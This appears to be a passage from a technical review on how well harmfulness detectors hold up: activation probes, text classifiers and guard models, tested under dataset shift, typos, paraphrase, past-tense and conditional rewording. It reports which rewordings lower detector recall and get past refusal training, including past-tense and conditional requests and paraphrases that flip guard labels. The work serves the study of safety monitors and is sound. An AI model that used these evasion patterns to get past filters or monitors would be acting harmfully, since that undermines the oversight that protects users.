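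*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the problem across 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes) as well as harmful requests. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so in these eleven any feature that identified the dataset also identified the label. A linear classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time.

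Ordinary cross-validation puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and the test portions, so a probe can score higher by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains on all but one dataset and tests on the remaining one. For a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

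This failure is milder than the one Wang and colleagues found, and the training data are a likely reason. Their probes on the same Llama model, each trained with only one harmful dataset, detected at most 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench. Fomin's probe, trained on many datasets, detected 91% and 43%. Moving the read position from the end of the user's message to the last token before the reply raised its HarmBench figure to 65%. The two studies differ in other ways, but a probe that detects 91% of an unseen dataset has learned more than the phrasing of a single dataset.

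To look for features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large number of more interpretable features. Let $w_j$ be the probe's weight on feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. The retention of the feature is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

so a feature that loses most of its weight when a single dataset is missing has a retention near zero. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 had a retention of at most 0.5. It would be natural to blame these 14 for the gap, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features took over their work. Fomin accordingly does not claim that they cause it.

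Removing the information that identifies a dataset isn't a solution either. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the datasets, performance on left-out datasets fell by an average of 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This is what one would expect if some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps detect harm. For example, the fact that a prompt is about burglary helps identify its dataset, but it is also legitimate evidence about whether the prompt is harmful.

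Switching to a new dataset changes the topics, lengths and formats of the prompts as well as their wording, and often the definition of "harmful" too. Even a large drop in performance on HarmBench therefore can't be attributed to wording alone. Isolating the effect of wording requires prompts that hold more of these other factors constant.

### Pairs that share their alarming words

XSTest partly achieves this. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including figurative language, words with two meanings and questions about historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts written as contrasts to them. For example, the question about killing a Python process is contrasted with one about killing a person. Since the alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts, a probe can't use them to predict the label.

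Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe contrasts. He trained probes on seven groups at a time and tested them on the eighth. The probes on four base models had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93. The best text-only classifier reached 0.73, one that used single words reached 0.68, and prompt length was no better than chance. The probe beat the best text-only classifier in every group for every model.

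This is hard to reconcile with the view that a probe can learn only trigger words and phrasing. However, the text-only baselines were weak. A word counter trained on a few hundred prompts can't learn that a Python process is software if none of those prompts mentions one. Sentence embeddings already encode that sort of information, but Tsatsos didn't include a classifier built on them. The probes clearly used something beyond word counts, but it may have been general information about what words mean.

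The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier also shrank on prompts from another source. Tsatsos trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on two parts of OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring how often models refuse harmless requests. One part has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process classified as safe, and the other has 655 that it classified as toxic. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. For the Llama model, the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the classifier overlapped.

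At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that part of what the probes detect is the appearance of harm. (The labels come from the benchmark's own moderation, so a few of these false alarms may be correct.)

Such results depend heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. When Alpaca prompts replaced the harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts, every probe had an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.998, so a test against Alpaca alone would have made the probes look excellent.

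Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. The threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Recall figures alone, such as those for HarmBench and AdvBench, can therefore make a probe look worse than it is.

### Same topic, different request

XSTest's pairs share alarming words but often differ in topic. For example, one prompt may be about a computer process and the other about a person. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Dominik Schwarz built 450 pairs that share a topic but differ in what they ask for. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed every one. An invented example would pair a request for help opening a neighbour's bicycle lock unnoticed with a request for help working out how a thief opened the user's own lock. Seventy of the 450 pairs formed the main test.

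Schwarz trained probes for five models on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, after removing the final punctuation. The probes' AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on the remaining AdvBench prompts and XSTest's safe prompts, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the 70 pairs. Two TF-IDF classifiers trained on the same prompts fell further, from about 0.98 to 0.54 and 0.57, little better than guessing. So even with this crude training set, the probes learned something about the requests that word counts did not capture.

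The probes would still have made poor filters. At a threshold meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Other types of classifier trained on the same activations flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The probes scored the harmful request above the harmless one in 83% to 93% of the pairs. The AUROC can still be much lower if the topic also affects the score. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about a bicycle lock score 5 and 4, and those about an exam score 2 and 1. The order is right in both pairs, but the harmful exam request scores below the harmless lock request. The AUROC is 3/4, and no single threshold classifies all four requests correctly.

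The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, whereas those of Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80%. This difference is weak evidence that Schwarz's probes responded more to meaning, because two TF-IDF classifiers, which rely on word counts, flagged only 0.8% and 4.8% of the same prompts. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest means little unless such a classifier has a higher one. XSTest's prompts are mostly questions and AdvBench's are commands, so a detector trained on AdvBench can leave XSTest's safe prompts unflagged because of their phrasing rather than their meaning.

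Schwarz also trained probes on the pairs, and these reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. The activations therefore contained the information needed to tell the two kinds of request apart, but the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had not fully used it.

With the same training but only the text as input, the TF-IDF classifiers reached 0.95 and a classifier on sentence embeddings reached 0.91. Adding activations to these text-only detectors brought no measurable improvement. Schwarz had checked every pair for a shared topic and a similar form, but the harmful and harmless members still differed enough in wording for the TF-IDF classifiers to separate them.

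## Typing errors and ordinary paraphrase

A typing error changes a request about as little as a rewording can. Anyone who reads "How do I chaet in my chemistry exam?" knows what the pupil wants, so a detector whose output changes because of the typo has made a mistake. David and colleagues, who checked that typos preserve intent, used errors like this to test activation probes. A few typos near the end of a message made one common kind of probe miss many more malicious prompts.

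### What a typo does to the activations

David and colleagues replaced a letter in each of 100 ordinary prompts, 100 to 300 words long, with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. They compared the activations for the mistyped and correct text at four layers each of a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. At the mistyped token, the activation vector kept roughly the same length but rotated by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer.

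If a vector of length $R$ rotates by an angle $\theta$, its tip moves a distance of

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert = 2R\,\sin(\theta/2).$$

Rotating a vector of length $R$ by 50° moves it a distance of $0.85R$. A linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of its weight vector $w$, so the rotation can change the score a lot if enough of the movement is along $w$.

The effect fell below 15% of its original size about ten tokens after the typo. A typo ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the activation at the closing token (the marker that ends the user's turn) by only 4.7°, a distance of $0.08R$. For comparison, the closing-token activations of two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average. Replacing the final question mark had more effect, rotating the closing token's activation by 7.9° when the replacement was a full stop and by 26.4° when it was a slash.

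In a short message, every word is near the end. When David and colleagues changed "France" to "Crance" in "What is the capital of France?", the activation at the read position rotated by 44°. The model still answered "Paris", after noting that the user probably meant France.

### Three small errors

For the main test, they trained a linear probe on the final token's activation in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The 168,440 prompts came from 29 public datasets, and about a third were malicious. They then made up to five small edits to each test prompt: a typo in the last word, another a few words earlier, a capital letter too soon, and two changes to the final punctuation. Not every edit was possible in every prompt, and the edits changed 3.3 characters on average.

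This test produced the drop in recall mentioned earlier, from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-alarm rate, with little change in AUROC. At a 5% false-alarm rate, recall fell by only 2.8 points. With typos added, the median change in the malicious prompts' scores was zero, but one in twenty prompts lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some harmless prompts also scored higher, which raised the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 1%.

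Numerical noise can't explain a loss of this size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that processing the same prompts with a different batch size or numerical precision changed fewer than one probe verdict in a thousand.

The figures are limited evidence about harmfulness probes for two reasons. Most of the malicious prompts were prompt injections, and fewer than 2% came from AdvBench and HarmBench, the corpus's two collections of plain harmful requests. The test prompts also came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and unfamiliar datasets hurt this probe much more than typos did. When David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, the probe's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate averaged 38.9% without typos, and adding typos lowered it by another 3.5 points. On the left-out datasets where recall was still high, typos did about as much damage as on familiar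 data.

### Where the probe takes its input

The disturbance is local, so a probe that uses many tokens should be less sensitive to it. David and colleagues compared five probes on messages with errors either near the end or in every second word. The table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Probe | Tokens used | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
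|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | closing token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, averaged | last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| MLP, averaged | whole message | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | whole message | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Max | whole message | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The read position matters much more here than the classifier's complexity. An MLP probe that read only the closing token lost 12.5 points when errors occurred near the end, about as much as the linear probe.

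Errors in every second word are a severe test, and they move the MLP that averages over the whole message from the smallest loss to the largest. David and colleagues explain that a plain average includes all the corrupted tokens, while attention and max probes can give more weight to the intact ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the linear probe also averages, over 16 tokens that contain just as many errors, and it loses only 4.5 points. The two probes also differ in their classifier and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

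The closing-token probe did better with errors in every second word than with three errors near the end. Errors in every second word often miss the last word and leave the punctuation unchanged, whereas the three errors near the end were designed to alter both.

### Reading a little later

An attention or max probe is one remedy, but it means replacing the detector. David and colleagues also tried two ways to keep the single-token linear probe. The first was to add random typos and punctuation errors to its training prompts. Recall on the mistyped prompts rose to 93.8%, 3.7 points below recall on clean text.

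Because the disturbance fades, the second remedy moves the probe's read position well past the last typo. After the model has processed the user's message, the system appends a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens, and the probe takes its input at the end of this text. The added tokens can still draw on the whole message through the model's attention mechanism. The system then discards them and lets the model reply from the end of the user's message, so the reply is unaffected.

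A probe retrained for the new position had a recall of 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on mistyped ones. It did better on mistyped prompts than the original probe had done on clean ones. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

It also raised accuracy on left-out datasets from 77.5% to 81.5%. This is a little surprising, because David and Fomin found that an unrelated sentence after the message didn't improve a Llama probe's AUROC on new data. A fixed ending might keep scores on a steadier scale, which would improve accuracy at a fixed threshold without improving the ranking. But recall on clean prompts also rose, from 38.9% to 47.2%, with the threshold reset for each dataset, so a steadier scale can't be the only reason.

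### Misspellings and synonyms in a word-count classifier

A word-count classifier can't recover a misspelled word this way. If the misspelling was absent from its training data, it has no weight and adds nothing to the score. In the made-up exam classifier from the first section, "How do I cheat in my chemistry exam without getting caught?" scored 2.8. If the pupil types "chaet", the request loses the 2.4 points for "cheat" and scores 0.4, still above the threshold of zero. If "caught" is misspelled as well, the score falls to −0.9 and the request passes. A typo in "chemistry" alone would raise the score to 3.4, because that word has a negative weight.

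Random typos have little effect on this classifier. No single misspelled word changes its classification of the request, and only 2 of the 55 possible pairs do: "cheat" with "caught", and "cheat" with "exam", which leaves the score at exactly zero. The effect depends on whether the typos fall in the trigger words, whereas with the closing-token probe it depends mainly on how close they are to the end.

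Synonyms cause the same loss. "How do I copy in my chemistry exam without getting spotted?" also scores −0.9, because the classifier has no weight for "copy" or "spotted". More training data would probably help more with synonyms than with typing errors. A larger collection of harmful prompts would probably contain both synonyms, so the classifier would learn weights for them, but it would contain few of the many ways to mistype "cheat".

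Some text-only classifiers, including the one that did best in Tsatsos's tests, count short sequences of characters instead of words, so they can partly recognise a misspelled word. "Cheating" contains six three-letter sequences, and four of them remain in "cheatign". This works less well for short words, since "cheat" and "chaet" have no three-letter sequences in common. Character sequences also don't help with a synonym such as "copy", though sentence embeddings can.

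Misspelled trigger words can also make activation probes less accurate. David and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and others, who altered characters in the harmful keywords of AdvBench prompts. Probe accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% on four open models. Without testing a word-count classifier on the same prompts, we can't tell whether the probes had any advantage over it.

### Guard models and paraphrased replies

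*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tests whether paraphrasing a reply changes the output of guard models, which are full language models. It covers six of them, two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. A small Qwen model wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, and paraphrased each reply several times. The same model judged whether each paraphrase had kept the meaning.

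The guard models gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the boundary between "unsafe" and "safe". Pinneri and Louizos define the label flip rate as the share of original replies for which at least one paraphrase received the opposite label. They calculated it separately for replies that the guard model had first rated confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 and above).

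| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

The first column is the worrying one, because a guard model labelled at least one paraphrase safe for between a third and three quarters of the replies it had confidently labelled unsafe. But the measure is harsh, because a reply counts as flipped if the label changes for even one paraphrase. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, 40% of replies with ten paraphrases would count as flipped.

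Pinneri and Louizos also give an average for each model, from 28% to 51%. Each average weights the three columns equally, regardless of how many replies they contain, so the 44.5% for the 8B Llama Guard model doesn't mean that 44.5% of all replies flipped. Some groups may have been very small, since the unrounded rates include 83.33% and 76.92%, which match 5 out of 6 and 10 out of 13.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, 64% of the pairs that the Qwen judge accepted were close enough in meaning to count as equivalent. A stricter confidence cut-off raised this above 90%, but then the judge found only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. One of the printed examples turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lets authorised people in, and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21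 to 0.90. If the paraphrasing model tends to soften what it rewrites, that would help explain why unsafe replies flipped so much more often than safe ones, and some of those flips would be correct.

The hand-written paraphrases are better evidence. Pinneri and Louizos wrote and checked different ways to refuse a request, then scored each as a reply to many prompts. The larger Llama Guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average safety score of 0.98, but for at least one prompt its score differed by 0.96 from that of a longer refusal. Large differences were rare, but they occurred even between two polite refusals.

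Unusual styles had more effect. When the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama or pirates, the flip rate for confidently safe replies rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for the larger Llama Guard, and from 0.77% to 49% for the smaller Granite Guardian. Pinneri and Louizos lowered most of the flip rates by training the guard models to score paraphrases consistently. All of these experiments used reworded model replies, so they don't establish how often a guard model changes its verdict when a user rewords a request.

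### Activation probes under plain paraphrase

Direct tests of harmfulness probes on ordinary paraphrases are scarce. Wang and colleagues paraphrased only prompts they had already made harmless. SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, includes surface rewordings that allow a closer comparison. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a detector on the observation that a harmful prompt's activations align increasingly with a "harm direction" from layer to layer. They say this pattern is stable across paraphrases but give no recall or AUROC figure for this claim.

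One reason for the shortage may be that good paraphrases are hard to produce in bulk. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a limitation and uses typos, altered punctuation, unusual word order and machine translation instead. Another difficulty is keeping the test separate from the training data. Li and colleagues found that the training and test sets of their older experiments contained the same requests in different framings. In a later study, they kept all versions of a request in the same set. A paraphrase test needs the same precaution, or a probe can score well by recognising a request from training.

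The closest measurements come from probes that detect things other than harmfulness, and two of them show large losses in performance. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. A linear probe could tell the two copies' activations apart almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to near chance when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions. The probe clearly depended on wording, but this result may have little bearing on harmfulness probes, because the probe had to detect which training a model had received, not anything about the request.

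Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tried to predict whether a model had changed its answer to please the user. Their monitors were small trainable additions to the model that could use all of its activations. Monitors that worked from the original conversation had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models. Monitors trained and tested on a light paraphrase of the same conversation had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.91. When only the chat formatting changed, the AUROC was 0.95 to 0.97, so most of the loss came from the change of words.

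These monitors had paraphrases in their training data, so unfamiliar wording can't be the explanation. But they were predicting how the model had behaved on the original text, and a paraphrase can change that behaviour. A harmfulness probe's task is easier in this respect, because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful.

A probe may do worse on altered text because its boundary is in the wrong place, even though the activations still contain the information, or because the information itself has become harder to extract. Haller and colleagues trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones and retrained them on each altered version of the text, which helps to separate these causes. The retrained probes still did worse as the text became less like ordinary writing, which points to the second cause. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the steepest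 decline, so larger size did not prevent the problem.

For malicious prompts, the first cause seems to matter more. When David and colleagues retrained their closing-token probe with typos, it recovered about 70% of the lost recall from activations at the same position. Recognising a malicious prompt may depend less on exact wording than recalling whether a statement is true does, but neither study tested both tasks.

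## Past tense, grammatical mood and hypothetical framing

Unlike most typos, a change of tense can make it unclear what someone is asking for. "How did people open this bicycle lock?" may be a question about the past or a request for instructions that still work. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests often answered them when they were put in the past tense.

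Later models vary in how well they resist past-tense requests. OpenAI (2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with about 20 kinds of rewording and disguise. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted most of them but were weakest against the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more often. These comparisons are impressions from reading the answers, and OpenAI warns that its automatic grader made many mistakes. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on several past-tense versions of each of 100 harmful requests. The models answered between 28% and 51% of the requests. Neither study covers the frontier models of 2026.

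A refusal that disappears in the past tense is a failure only if the request is still the same one.

### How thieves opened a lock in the 1990s

The question "How did bicycle thieves open this lock in the 1990s?" can be answered truthfully at different levels of detail. One good answer is that the lock had a weak mechanism, word spread, and the manufacturer replaced it. A fuller answer adds what kind of tool the thieves used and how long it took. A third gives every step, precisely enough to repeat. Only the third would satisfy someone who had asked "How do I open this lock without the key?"

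So the past-tense question has no fixed label. Its label depends on how much detail it asks for, and often it doesn't say.

| Question | What would satisfy the asker | Same request as "How do I open this lock without the key?" |
|---|---|---|
| Why did thieves in the 1990s look for this lock? | a general account | no |
| How did thieves open this lock in the 1990s? | a general account or full instructions | unclear |
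| What did thieves do to open this lock, step by step? | full instructions | yes, if the method still works |

The last condition depends on facts that aren't in the sentence. Even full instructions are harmless if nobody has used the lock for twenty years, but the date in the question makes no difference if half the bicycles at the station have one.

OpenAI published examples at both ends of this range. When asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, the two Claude models listed segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience, much as a school textbook would. When asked how restaurant owners used to hide problems from health inspectors, OpenAI's o4-mini gave detailed advice that an owner could still use. OpenAI presents both replies as failures, but only the second clearly gives the asker what the original request was for.

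The past tense changes a request more when the original asked for a piece of writing, much as with Jordan's explanatory twins. A good answer to "How did pupils forge doctors' notes?" doesn't include a doctor's note. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed this with OpenAI's o1 models, which often explained in general terms how to write an article instead of writing it. Their judge models could compare the answers with the original request, but still counted many such answers as successes.

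JBB-Behaviors, the benchmark behind most of these results, has 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands. Some of them ask for a blog post or a list of tips. A past-tense version of such a command needs its own label.

### Suppositions and stories

The question "Suppose someone wanted to open this lock without the key. How would they do it?" changes the answer less than the past-tense question does, though it looks further from the plain request. Only the person who wants the lock open is hypothetical. The method has to work on the real lock, so the answer is the same set of instructions. Karne therefore graded a reply to "how might one go about" something as a reply to "how do I".

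The supposition does remove evidence of the aim. The lock's owner, its designer and a thief could all type the sentence, whereas fewer people could have written "my neighbour's lock". This makes the request less explicit but doesn't change what it asks for. Other suppositions do. "Suppose someone wanted to steal bicycles here. How would the station staff notice?" opens with the same words but asks for something a thief could use only indirectly.

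Fiction is more like the past tense. "Write a scene in which a thief opens this lock outside a station" needs a thief, some tension and a lock that ends up open. The method doesn't have to work, and most readers wouldn't notice if it was nonsense. "Ten seconds later the lock lay on the pavement" gives a writer a usable scene without helping a thief. If the prompt requires the scene to be accurate enough for a reader to copy, it is again a request for instructions, only presented as a story.

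Past-tense and fictional prompts are most reliable for testing detectors when they specify how much detail the answer should include. Prompts in the middle row of the table could form a separate group, because a detector may be right to score them lower than the plain request.

### Refusals by sentence form

Turning a command into a past-tense question changes both its tense and its grammatical mood (the form that marks a sentence as a command, a question or a statement). Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes in *Mood Matters*. They had a Llama model rewrite the commands in JBB-Behaviors, 100 harmful and 100 harmless on related topics, in seven other forms each. Four were questions (present, past, future and passive). The others were a statement, a conditional about a hypothetical case, and a "nominalised" version that turns the action into a noun, as in "the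 opening of a lock".

The table gives the refusals of Gemma-2 2B, the small model that they studied most closely.

| Sentence form | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 100% | 25% |
| Statement | 98% | 30% |
| Passive question | 90% | 8% |
| Present-tense question | 89% | 16% |
| Future-tense question | 88% | 16% |
| Past-tense question | 83% | 17% |
| Nominalised | 79% | 13% |
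| Conditional | 76% | 8% |

(A harmful request counts as refused unless a guard model judged the answer both compliant and harmful, so some of these "refusals" may be harmless answers.)

For this model, most of the past-tense effect comes from phrasing the request as a question. Changing a command to a present-tense question reduces refusals by 11 out of 100, and changing that question to the past tense reduces them by six more, a small difference for a set of this size.

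Refusals of harmless requests also fall, from 25% for commands to 8% for conditionals, so the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests stays between 66 and 82 points. If the model's refusals were used as a harmfulness classifier, its accuracy would be between 83% and 91% for every sentence form. Changing the form mainly changes how readily this model refuses, much as moving a threshold would, and has little effect on how well its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

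Klerings and colleagues also tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, giving each one ten attempts at every harmful request. The conditional was the worst sentence form in every model. The share of requests that a model answered harmfully at least once was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for conditionals than for commands. In three of the model families, the larger model had the bigger increase.

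This fits poorly with one explanation of the original finding. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the future tense lowered refusals less than the past tense did, and suggested that the models' training data might contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events. If that were the reason, models should have refused conditionals more reliably than most other forms.

The rewriting model was told to preserve the meaning, but the manual spot checks covered grammar and sentence form, not whether the original and rewritten requests should get the same answer. In some cases where a refusal disappeared after rewriting, particularly with past-tense and nominalised versions, the new answer may therefore be a reasonable response to a changed request.

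### A feature for commands

Klerings and colleagues then looked for the part of Gemma-2 2B's computation that connects sentence form to refusal. They started from a known "refusal direction" $r$, the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at layer 15. The refusal signal is $R = r \cdot x$, where $x$ is the activation vector at the prompt's final token. A sparse autoencoder gave them a list of features in earlier layers, each with its own direction $d_i$. For each feature they calculated

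$$RG_i = d_i \cdot \nabla R,$$

where $\nabla R$ is the gradient of the refusal signal with respect to the activations in the earlier layer. A large positive value means that strengthening the feature slightly would push the model towards refusal. They averaged this over harmful conditionals that the model had answered, since a small push could still change the outcome for those.

They kept the 50 highest-ranking features in each of the first five layers that were also more active in commands than in conditionals, as measured on separate collections of text. From these they picked features whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing. The strongest was feature 3347 in layer 5, whose machine-written label is "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

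To test it, they added the feature's direction to the activations at every token of the prompt without changing the text. The model then refused all 97 harmful prompts it had previously answered across the seven other sentence forms. Three randomly chosen features, added at the same strength, caused refusals in only 18% of cases on average. Adding the original feature also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless prompts it had previously answered, depending on the form.

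Subtracting the feature from harmful commands had a weaker effect. The model had refused all 100 commands, and afterward it gave harmful answers to 8% and harmless answers to 23%. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal needs something like both a harmful topic and the form of a command. In a separate control, three larger models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands, which supports this conclusion.

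The comparison with random features rules out that just any disturbance of this size causes refusals, but it is weaker evidence that grammar causes them. Klerings and colleagues selected feature 3347 partly because it pushes towards refusal, and the random features were not selected for this. A stricter control would use features that push towards refusal just as strongly but are unrelated to sentence form.

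Two of the other features that worked have labels about phrases that begin with "how to", and adding them turned 91% and 96% of the answered harmful prompts into refusals. The features that worked in a Qwen and a Llama model have labels about instructions and guidance. These features could be signs that the user wants instructions, which is a matter of content as well as grammar. A model that refuses less when a prompt looks less like a request for instructions is responding partly to the difference between the rows of the bicycle-lock table.

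Training data seem to create much of the dependence on form. In the three open training collections that Klerings and colleagues examined, 59% to 87% of prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and the training stage. They also trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two different sets of safety examples. When all the examples were commands, the model refused every harmful command, but within ten attempts it answered 38% of harmful present-tense questions, 58% of past-tense questions and 85% of conditionals. When the examples came in mixed forms, it answered 10%, 10% and 8% of these, but also 23% of harmful commands. With the command-only examples, the past tense added 20 points to the effect of asking a question, more than it did in Gemma.

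### A probe trained only on commands

*Mood Matters* also directly tests a probe on past-tense prompts, which is rare. The probe is a version of Latent Guard that averages each prompt's activations over all tokens. Klerings and colleagues built it from 70% of the commands in JBB-Behaviors and tested it on the other 30%, in all eight sentence forms. Accuracy was around 70% for commands and for every other form, including past-tense questions.

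They take this to mean that the models still represent harm when the sentence form changes, and that only the refusal fails. Park and colleagues infer something similar about the past tense, but they didn't measure harmfulness with a probe. The result is encouraging, but steady accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears. By the same measure, Gemma-2 2B's refusals are also steady. If a new sentence form lowered the scores of harmful and harmless prompts alike, the probe would miss more harmful prompts and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, and its accuracy could stay at 70%. Recall on the harmful prompts alone, for each form, would show whether this happened.

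The design also spared the probe the difficulty that most probes face. Its harmful and harmless training prompts were all commands, so being a command revealed nothing about the label. A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Let $h$ be the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts of the same form, and $m$ the average difference between commands and other forms. Assume that the two differences simply add up and are at right angles. If a share $p_+$ of the harmful training prompts and a share $p_-$ of the harmless ones are commands, a probe that subtracts one class average from the other has the weights

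$$w = h + (p_+ - p_-)\,m.$$

Rewriting a harmful command as a question moves its activations by $-m$, so its score changes by

$$-\,w \cdot m = -(p_+ - p_-)\,\lVert m\rVert^2,$$

while the difference in score between a harmful and a harmless prompt of the same form is $\lVert h\rVert^2$. Suppose $h$ and $m$ are equally long. If 90% of the harmful prompts and 50% of the harmless ones are commands, the rewritten prompt loses 40% of that difference. If both shares are 100%, as in *Mood Matters*, it loses nothing.

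A probe trained mostly on commands will therefore not necessarily fail on questions, because the effect depends on whether commands are more common in one class than in the other. Wang and colleagues trained some of their probes on harmful questions and harmless instructions that were mostly commands. Turning a harmful command into a question, in any tense, should raise the score such a probe gives it rather than lower it.

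### What each detector should lose

Putting a request in the past tense should barely change a word-count classifier's score, because the nouns stay the same and English questions with "did" keep the verb in its basic form. The made-up exam classifier gives "How did a pupil cheat in a chemistry exam without getting caught?" a score of 2.8, the same as the plain request, because every weighted word remains.

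A real classifier would also have weights for openers. If it learned 0.8 for the pair "how to" and −0.8 for "did", which is common in history questions, "Tell me how to cheat in my chemistry exam without getting caught" would score 3.6 and the past-tense question 2.0, still well above the threshold of zero. The drop in score would matter more for a request about opening a bicycle lock, which has no strong trigger word to offset it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a similar pattern in refusals. The past tense had less effect on topics such as harassment, and they suspected this was because the prompts still contained words conspicuous enough to trigger a refusal.

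Text-only detectors that do more than count words can lose much more. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the o1 models, OpenAI's input filter blocked 78% of the present-tense requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. They had no access to the filter, so its design is unknown, but its block rate should not have fallen that far if it relied on nouns alone. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* that 11 language models instructed to act as filters let through 75% of past-tense questions on average. In one case, GPT-5 explained that the question showed an academic interest.

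An activation probe with the usual unbalanced training set would be expected to do worse on past-tense prompts, but *Mood Matters* doesn't test that case and the other evidence is indirect. Activations carry information about tense. Park and colleagues trained linear probes on single attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) of Llama 3.1 8B, and the best probe distinguished past from present with 77% accuracy. A harmfulness probe could therefore learn to use tense if it helped to separate the training prompts.

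Scores also fall when the phrasing changes along with the dataset. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a probe trained on AdvBench, whose prompts are mostly commands. Its average score was 0.97 on AdvBench's harmful prompts and 0.49 on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which are mostly questions. Adding a second harmful dataset to the training data raised the average on XSTest's unsafe prompts to 0.89, but it also raised the false alarm rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 12% to 64%. The topics changed too, so the drop between datasets can't be attributed to phrasing alone. Karne's probes and guard models also flagged requests less often when the wording was indirect, but that wording changed more than the grammar.

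The token position a probe reads should also matter. Activations at the last token before the reply reflect refusal, which depends on sentence form. A probe that reads this token could therefore lose recall on past-tense questions, even if commands made up the same share of both classes in its training set.

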